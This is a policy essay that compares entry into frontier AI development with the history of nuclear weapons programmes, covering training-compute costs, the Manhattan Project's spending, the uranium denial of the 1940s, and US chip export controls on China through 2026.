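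South Korea shows how a long list of projects can mislead. CNAS names it among the few places with working programmes in compute, models and data. Yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating there in June.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states should stop trying to train frontier models and instead make sure they can run good ones. They estimate that a secure national facility for running open-weight models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while frontier training costs billions. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its Kimi K3, which most governments could afford. A state has full control of the weights it downloads, unlike the countries that hosted American nuclear weapons, but it still depends on the developer for the next version.

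### A joint project by middle powers

A more ambitious proposal is for these states to build a frontier model together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) compare four strategies for countries that have strong research and some compute but cannot keep up alone. They consider a partnership the only way for such countries to reach the frontier, keep control and afford the cost. Buying access to closed models leaves a country open to being cut off, open-weight models trail the frontier and may stop being released, and national champions duplicate one another's spending.

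Their economic argument rests on fixed costs. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so ten countries can share one bill. The bill is rising fast, however. They start from $480 million for a leading training run in 2025 and assume growth of 2.4 times a year, which gives

$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

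in 2028. A leading cluster goes from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion over the same period, at 1.9 times a year. They warn that such projections are uncertain, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that good methods can keep a run well below the trend.

The partners would have considerable resources. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expect by 2027. They also count 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This count overstates the talent the partners already have, because it includes Europeans and Canadians who work for American companies. Those researchers might be persuaded to come home, but the partnership would have to compete with some of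 the highest salaries in the world.

Supporters often cite Airbus. Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", which described how European governments pooled money and talent in the 1970s to build a competitor to Boeing. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is a closer precedent that succeeded. It grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together, and it still supplies reactors around the world. An earlier nuclear partnership failed. France, West Germany and Italy agreed in 1957 and 1958 to cooperate on nuclear weapons and share the cost of an enrichment plant, but de Gaulle ended the arrangement soon after returning to power in 1958 because he wanted a purely French bomb.

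Both successes involved products that change slowly. An airliner sells for decades, and a centrifuge plant can run for as long. A frontier model is obsolete within a year, so a partnership that spends two years negotiating sites and budget shares will have planned for a model that is already out of date. Abecassis and colleagues recognise the danger and want independent managers who can decide quickly, with the member states limited to oversight. That would help with daily decisions, but governments would still have to agree on a much larger budget every year or two.

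Leicht thinks a country serious about independence must compete at the frontier, but he says middle powers are not set up to do so at all. He points out that even xAI and Meta have struggled close to the frontier. In an interview summarised by Reed, he says the project probably won't happen.

The supply of chips is a more basic weakness. The partnership is meant to end dependence on American models, but it would buy American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Washington could restrict their export, as it already does for China. The partners have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. But using it against the United States would put the alliance at risk, and the countries most worried about Russia would be the least willing to try.

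Together, these objections make a frontier model from such a partnership unlikely in the next few years, more because of politics than the cost of training. A less ambitious version is easier to defend. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. The partnership's members would get roughly the capability they can already download from Chinese developers, but they would decide for themselves whether to produce a next version.

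## What entry costs in material, money and time

The second premise is that few actors have the capability because entry requires a scarce and costly physical input. Nuclear history supports this well, since producing the fissile material took most of the money and largely determined the date of the first test. In AI, many companies could raise enough money to pay for the compute for a single training run, but the research around that run and serving customers cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

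### The two routes to fissile material

A state that chooses enrichment needs about 127 tonnes of natural uranium to supply the uranium-235 in one tonne of 90 per cent enriched uranium. Real plants need more because they always leave some uranium-235 behind. Separation is also slow. At Oak Ridge, the United States relied mainly on gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. Each barrier changed the mixture so little that the gas had to cross thousands of them in the plant, K-25, which was half a mile long.

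The plutonium route avoids enrichment, because some reactors can run on natural uranium, but it needs other large plants. The uranium spends weeks or months in the reactor, and each tonne then contains at most a few hundred grams of plutonium. The spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to extract the plutonium by remote control, behind thick concrete.

Four of the five states tested a plutonium device first. The United States paid to produce both plutonium and enriched uranium at once. Its test in New Mexico used plutonium from Hanford, and the Hiroshima bomb three weeks later used uranium from Oak Ridge. The Soviet Union, Britain and France began with plutonium from reactors in the Urals, at Windscale in north-west England and at Marcoule in southern France. China had also planned to produce both materials, but after Soviet advisers left in 1960 it concentrated on an enrichment plant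 at Lanzhou, and its first device used uranium.

Three of these programmes tested a bomb soon after they began producing the material for it. The Soviet Union started its first production reactor in June 1948 and tested 14 months later. Britain started its first Windscale reactor in October 1950, two years before its test. China's Lanzhou plant produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before the Chinese test.

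### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks the sum down by site, with figures from an official history.

| Site | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25, enrichment by gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27.1% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12, enrichment with electromagnets | $478 million | 25.3% |
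| Oak Ridge: everything else | $199 million | 10.5% |
| Hanford: plutonium reactors and extraction plants | $390 million | 20.6% |
| Los Alamos: bomb design | $74 million | 3.9% |
| Materials, research, overheads and heavy water | $237 million | 12.5% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford took 84 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos took 4 per cent. According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, a small part of the Oak Ridge spending went towards plutonium, because the pilot reactor was there. Staffing was similarly uneven, with a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos during the war and tens of thousands at Oak Ridge.

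The first entrant paid more than a later one needed to. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work, so the US Army built plants for three kinds of uranium enrichment and for plutonium production. Y-12 cost a quarter of the project's total, and the government shut most of it down by the end of 1946 because K-25 enriched uranium more cheaply. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost $464 million, also about a quarter of the total. A state that already knew plutonium would work could have aimed to spend closer to that sum, though it would also have had to pay for uranium and research.

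The Manhattan Project also required government authority as well as money. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the US government used wartime powers to take the land for the three main sites and gave some residents only 30 days to leave. A later entrant could avoid spending money on methods that had failed, but it still had to build a new heavy industry that at first had no customers besides the weapons program.

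### The chips for one training run

At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP, the Californian threshold.

One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long common in training. Large runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A run of 90 days lasts 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

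10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 30 per cent utilisation the answer rises to about 43,000. With 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's speed, it falls to 16,000.

The price follows from the number of chip-hours, about 69 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. During that year its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts other chips by how many H100s would match them. With steady percentage growth the average was about 900,000, and the price per hour comes to

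$16 billion ÷ (900,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.

At that rate the run costs about $140 million. Prices have since gone up. In May, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 and part of a second site at up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of the rent were for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour and the run would cost about $400 million.

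The six-operations rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal of compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, although more compute at that stage still helps. According to backslashN, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP across both stages. Many used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A typical 2026 Claude model therefore took less compute than the worked example.

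Most governments and hundreds of companies can afford a few hundred million dollars. If the final training run were the only cost of entry, the second premise would be false for AI.

### Experiments, failed runs and customers

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went on research and development, and an estimated third or less on serving customers. That leaves about $6 billion for research and training in six months, enough for more than forty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $140 million each, though Anthropic released far fewer models than that.

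Much of the difference goes to experiments. Researchers first try new data mixtures and training methods on small models, and most of these ideas do not help. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a team can compare the losses of several small trials and use only the most promising method in the large run. Some large models never go on sale. According to 凤凰网, the loss curve Anthropic published in December includes three internal models, dated August, September and November, that it had not released.

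OpenAI's spending has a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024, research had the larger share, and most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. DeepSeek's published training costs seemed surprisingly low partly because they covered only a final run.

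Epoch AI also estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column of the table below applies the worked example's assumptions to the middle estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90% range | Days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.8 |
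| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.9 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4.7 |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out. The column shows how small a part of a leading developer's capacity one run now needs. The 32,000 chips in the example are under 2 per cent of OpenAI's. No developer would actually train a model in two days, because a run can't spread efficiently over so many sites and the chips are needed for other work.

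An entrant with 32,000 chips thus has enough for one good training run but not for the thousands of trials needed to learn how to make it good. It could replace some of those trials by hiring people who already know the results. Outsiders cannot easily measure how far hiring can replace experiments, but the leaders, judging by their budgets, do not seem to consider the two equivalent.

### Two trends in the cost of compute

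In 2024, the cost of the final training run seemed likely to exclude almost everyone from frontier development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. He thought a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which by his figure used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was possible by 2030, and concluded that start-ups and academic groups could not raise the money. He also said that his proposals would be much weaker if training methods became much more efficient.

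The compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year, though Epoch AI cautions that data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. If compute had grown fourfold a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would use more than a hundred times GPT-4's compute by autumn 2026. Most of this year's Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's compute, although the strongest models may have used more. Even so, a developer can now stay at or near the frontier without following the old trend in run size.

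Total spending has kept growing on trend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the entire cost of the Manhattan Project. That project cost $21.6 billion in 1996 prices, by Brookings' conversion, or very roughly $45 billion today.

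However, the two sums are a poor guide to how hard entry is, because an AI developer has paying customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58 per cent of it. In 1945 a state could not recover any of the cost by selling what its programme made, so it had to be willing to pay for all of it out of taxes.

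Developers can also borrow against income they do not yet have. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. But Anthropic was already one of the leaders, and a newcomer without a successful model would find such loans harder to get. It would probably need a very rich owner or a profitable parent company.

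### How long entry took

The nuclear timelines below start with the political decision to build a bomb, or the closest equivalent to that decision, and end with the first test. The xAI timeline starts with the company's founding and ends with its first model at or near the frontier.

| Entrant | Start | Entry | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941: Roosevelt approves a major programme | July 1945 | 3.8 |
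| Soviet Union | August 1945: Stalin sets up a special committee | August 1949 | 4.0 |
| Britain | January 1947: a secret cabinet committee decides | October 1952 | 5.7 |
| France | December 1954: Mendès France backs a secret programme | February 1960 | 5.1 |
| China | January 1955: Mao and party leaders decide | October 1964 | 9.8 |
| xAI | March 2023: Musk founds the company | February 2025: Grok 3 | 1.9 |

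Some of the starting dates are open to dispute. The Soviet Union had run a small bomb project since 1943, and counting from then would raise its figure to more than six years. Historians disagree about how firm the French decision of 1954 was, and the formal order to prepare a test came only in April 1958. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, so Britain did not start from nothing in 1947. China took longest, partly because the Soviet Union withdrew its help halfway through.

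xAI did not start from nothing either. Elon Musk hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading groups, and the company raised about $12 billion from investors in 2024. Its first model, released in November 2023, was roughly as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT, which was then a year old. Grok 3, fifteen months later, took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

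The cluster that trained Grok 3 is in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 H100s there in 122 days during 2024 and doubled the number in another 92. That first batch was three times the size of the cluster in the worked example. Construction of K-25 at Oak Ridge began in 1943, and the plant was not in full operation until 1945.

xAI moved quickly because it could buy or rent what it needed. Nvidia had already designed the chips and its suppliers had already made them, the building existed, and xAI rented mobile gas turbines until the grid could supply enough power. In 1945, no state could buy a ready-made enrichment plant. One company is thin evidence for a general rule, and Musk could raise money faster than almost any other founder. But Moonshot was also founded in 2023, and it is now within about six months of the leaders.

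A company trying to repeat this today would face a tighter market. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). When it needed more at short notice in the third quarter, it paid $5.0 billion, at much higher prices than it pays for comparable compute under its long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term prices have risen more than 40 per cent since February. A newcomer can wait more than a year for cheaper chips or pay extra to start now. Either way, it is still likely to be faster than any member of the nuclear club, as long as someone will sell to it.

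### Paying to enter and paying to stay

Fissile material decays slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile loses less than a tenth of one per cent in twenty years. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and stopped making plutonium for them in 1988, and it still has thousands of warheads. Upkeep is expensive because other parts of a weapon age and the bombers, missiles and submarines need replacing. Most of what the five states spent on nuclear forces came after their first tests, but they spent it to match their rivals and did not need to spend it to stay in the club.

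An AI developer has no such stockpile, because its chips lose much of their value within a few years and its best model falls behind within one. According to Rijo, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by early November, spread over about two decades and nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. It will therefore have to pay for most of those commitments from future income or new financing. Competition also reduces that income. Lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

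A leading developer also can't easily save money by cutting research. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that inference used about a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and probably uses half or more now. It argues that the leading developers don't want this share to grow, because a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers is in effect a cloud provider, and its models will look poor within a year. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 fit that argument, since research still took the larger part.

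Staying close behind costs much less than leading. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, yet some of their models are only months behind. This weakens the second premise, unless the Chinese firms depend on work that the leaders could withhold.

The leaders' spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. Global investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth in their capacity would require that investment to more than double every year. That would be affordable only if the whole economy grew dramatically faster. The annual increase in spending will therefore probably shrink within a few years, but a developer would still have to replace its chips and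 train new models to keep its place.

By May 2026, fifteen months after Grok 3, xAI had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It was also planning to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents to remain competitive.

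## How leading states tried to keep others out

The third premise of the argument is that those who hold the scarce input can withhold it from new entrants. Leading states have tried this with uranium, with help in building bombs and, since 2022, with AI chips. In the nuclear cases they refused three countries, and each tested a bomb within little more than six years. Four years after the chip controls began, China's best developers are still close behind the American ones.

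### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another bomb material. Its chairman was Leslie Groves, the army general who ran the Manhattan Project. He wanted to secure ore for the American bomb and keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he first ran a secret survey of deposits in more than fifty countries. The project then paid the purchase money into his personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts his deposits for the Trust at $37.5 million by 1947, about 2 per cent of the project's cost.

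The richest mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. In a 1944 agreement published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Belgium approved the sale of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide to the Trust.

In a secret letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium then being produced. He also considered large, low-grade deposits that a state might mine in ten years or more, whatever the cost. The Trust's countries held only 35 per cent of these, and the rest were in Russia and Argentina. Groves thought the Soviet Union could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and he ruled out control of the whole world supply.

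Stalin was willing to disregard the costs. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) recounts that the Soviet secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore in the spring of 1945 and used prisoners to mine more in Central Asia. The Red Army captured better deposits as it advanced. According to the Historical Association, Groves controlled two of the three known sources of uranium by the end of 1943. Soviet troops occupied the mines at the third, Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, in August 1945. The Soviet Union also opened mines across the border in East Germany, and its search teams found uranium left over from the German wartime programme. By 1948 it had enough uranium for an industrial programme, though it did not find a rich deposit in a secure part of its own territory until 1963.

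The Trust therefore made the Soviet bomb more expensive and probably somewhat later. Soviet participants later said that the uranium found in and around Germany had saved them at least a year. If so, a shortage of ore was holding the programme back, and free access to Congo ore might have brought the test forward by a similar amount. The Trust is unlikely to have delayed the test by much more than that, because the Soviet Union took 4.0 years from Stalin's decision to its first test and the United States, with plenty of ore, had taken 3.8.

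### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

American officials and scientists disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, were among the first to forecast a date. They told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that it could take three or four years, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. A year later, Stimson gave a range of four to twenty years in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*.

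| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947 or 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | 2 years too late |
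| CIA | 24 August 1949 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | nearly 4 years too late |

Groves had given two shorter ranges earlier that autumn. Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly. Unlike most of the physicists, Groves knew that the Trust had cornered the known uranium. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, since ore and heavy industry slowed the Soviet programme more than physics did. Groves's mistake was to assume the Soviet economy would operate under normal conditions, when Stalin was ready to neglect civilian needs and strip factories from Eastern Europe.

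The CIA made a similar mistake with better evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. Analysts calculated that each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. They also believed that the Soviet Union had about 2,700 tons of uranium oxide, including reserves still in the ground, which would have run out in a little over three years at that rate. They trusted the ore estimate, which was based on pre-war geological surveys, and concluded that the programme was going badly. Because they were confident that denial was working, they dismissed good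 evidence that it had failed. Five days before the Soviet test, they repeated the forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953.

### Britain and China lose their partners

The United States also withheld help from Britain, its ally. Britain had joined its bomb research to the American project under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation after the war. Few American officials knew about the second agreement, and Congress was unaware of it when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act. The Act made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain.

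Britain could still bargain with its claim on the Trust's ore. A 1946 proposal in the Office of the Historian's records would have split deliveries equally between Britain and the United States. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have all the Congo ore for two years and gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb. In return it received information in nine fields, which did not include weapon design.

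There is no agreed figure for how long the Act delayed Britain. Britain took 5.7 years to get from decision to test, about two years longer than the United States, but shortages of steel and skilled workers explain some of the difference. The Act probably harmed British plutonium production more than bomb design. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb itself at Los Alamos, but Britain had seen little of the plutonium plants at Hanford and had to design its own.

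The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified. Because allies had to make that progress before they could get American help, the rule gave others a reason to start their own programmes.

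The Soviet Union went further than the United States had, because it withdrew help from a programme it had agreed to support. In October 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. In June 1959 it sent a letter saying it would not deliver them, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its remaining advisers, who took many of the plans with them. China gave its bomb project the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter.

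In July 1959 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the ministry responsible to prepare for eight years of work without Soviet help, which would have meant a bomb in 1967. China tested one in October 1964, a little over five years later. Before ending its aid, the Soviet Union had delivered much of the equipment for the Lanzhou enrichment plant and trained many of the people who would run it. The loss of aid did more damage to the plutonium route, and China's first production reactor did not start until 1966. Famine struck China in the same years, so it is impossible to isolate the delay caused by the loss of aid. The help China received before 1960 may well have saved more time than China lost when it ended.

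Britain and China both kept what they had learned before their partners cut them off, and a bomb programme has to acquire that knowledge only once. Belfield points out that a stockpile of chips does not last in the same way. This is the best reason to expect that denying states chips will work better than denying them nuclear help did.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export regulator, began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced ones. The first rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips that calculated nearly as fast but had slower connections.

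BIS dropped the connection test a year later. The main limit became total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

more than three times the new limit of 4,800. The 2023 rules also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

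American policy moved back and forth over the next two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS was trying to keep customers away from the main Chinese substitute as well as keep advanced chips out of China.

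In January 2026 BIS loosened its rules by reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that supply in the United States was sufficient. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

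The United States then tightened its controls twice. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need a licence for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that it had been unclear whether Chinese AI companies could obtain the chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by someone else.

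The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, and data centres that work together as one system count as one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

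The threshold is low, equal to 750 H100s at 16,000 each. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and would take 750 of them more than ten years. A Chinese developer could rent 750 chips at each of many unconnected sites but could not easily train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. Scattered chips are more useful for serving customers and for small experiments.

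### Smuggling, renting and Huawei

Smuggling was one of the main ways Chinese developers got compute despite the controls before November. Outsiders know little about its scale. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Some chips also got past the controls on manufacturing. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

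Renting was probably China's largest source of advanced American chips. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that foreign data centres would give China the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By the 2026 figure, all of China's renters together had fewer rented chips than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The 2027 forecast predates the remote-access rule, which is meant to prevent that growth.

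Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, provides the domestic alternative. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, forecasts that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much compute. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output for the year would be equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. China's rented foreign compute therefore exceeded a full year of production by its main chip designer.

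Evidence from one large site is similar. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then inferred which chips were probably inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Three of the buildings were already running, with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

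By the middle estimate, Horinger could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five weeks if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s. A large training run therefore remains possible in China despite the controls, even on Chinese chips. But the controls limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run and how many customers their companies can serve, and staying near the frontier takes more computing power for those uses than for large training runs.

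DeepSeek is the best-known developer to have moved some of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2026 the technology site TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving a model is less demanding than training one, because each copy of the model runs on a fairly small group of chips, while training requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into technical problems and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. Huawei's chips and software have improved since then, but heavy use in serving is not yet evidence that they can replace Nvidia's in the largest training runs.

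### Whether fewer suppliers means firmer control

If ease of control depends on the number of suppliers, AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield compares them with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, controls because they have both civil and nuclear uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. For example, ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

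Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, bought parts for it from companies in several European countries, and if one supplier refused, he could try another. Robichaud argues in Asterisk magazine that the export controls built up after India's 1974 nuclear test increased the cost, time and risk of making a bomb, but that a determined state could still succeed.

The uranium Trust is the strongest evidence that controlling a concentrated supply does not necessarily keep others out. A single buyer controlled 97 per cent of known output, which is as concentrated as many steps of the chip supply chain, but the Soviet Union still got its ore within a few years by mining lower-grade deposits. Western analysts counted ore as high-grade if it was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Producing a tonne of uranium from ore that poor took 50 to 100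 tonnes of rock instead of two, but the metal was equally good. The Trust's share of existing output did not measure how hard it would be for another state to start producing uranium.

By that second measure, chips are much harder to replace than ore. Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce machines comparable to ASML's until after 2030. Without them, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia connects 72 in its fastest groups. The Soviet Union made do with poor ore in a similar way, but using many slow chips takes more electricity and loses more time to communication between them, and SMIC can make only a limited number.

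A few manufacturers can supply many owners. Nvidia's chips go to cloud companies, resellers and data centres worldwide, which may pass them on or rent them out. The US government kept its fissile material in its own custody, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to track millions of chips in private hands. Belfield suggests a register that gives every chip a unique number, starting with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

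He also describes a way to check where a chip is, in which a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The check would show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Beijing, but not who was renting a chip that had stayed in Singapore.

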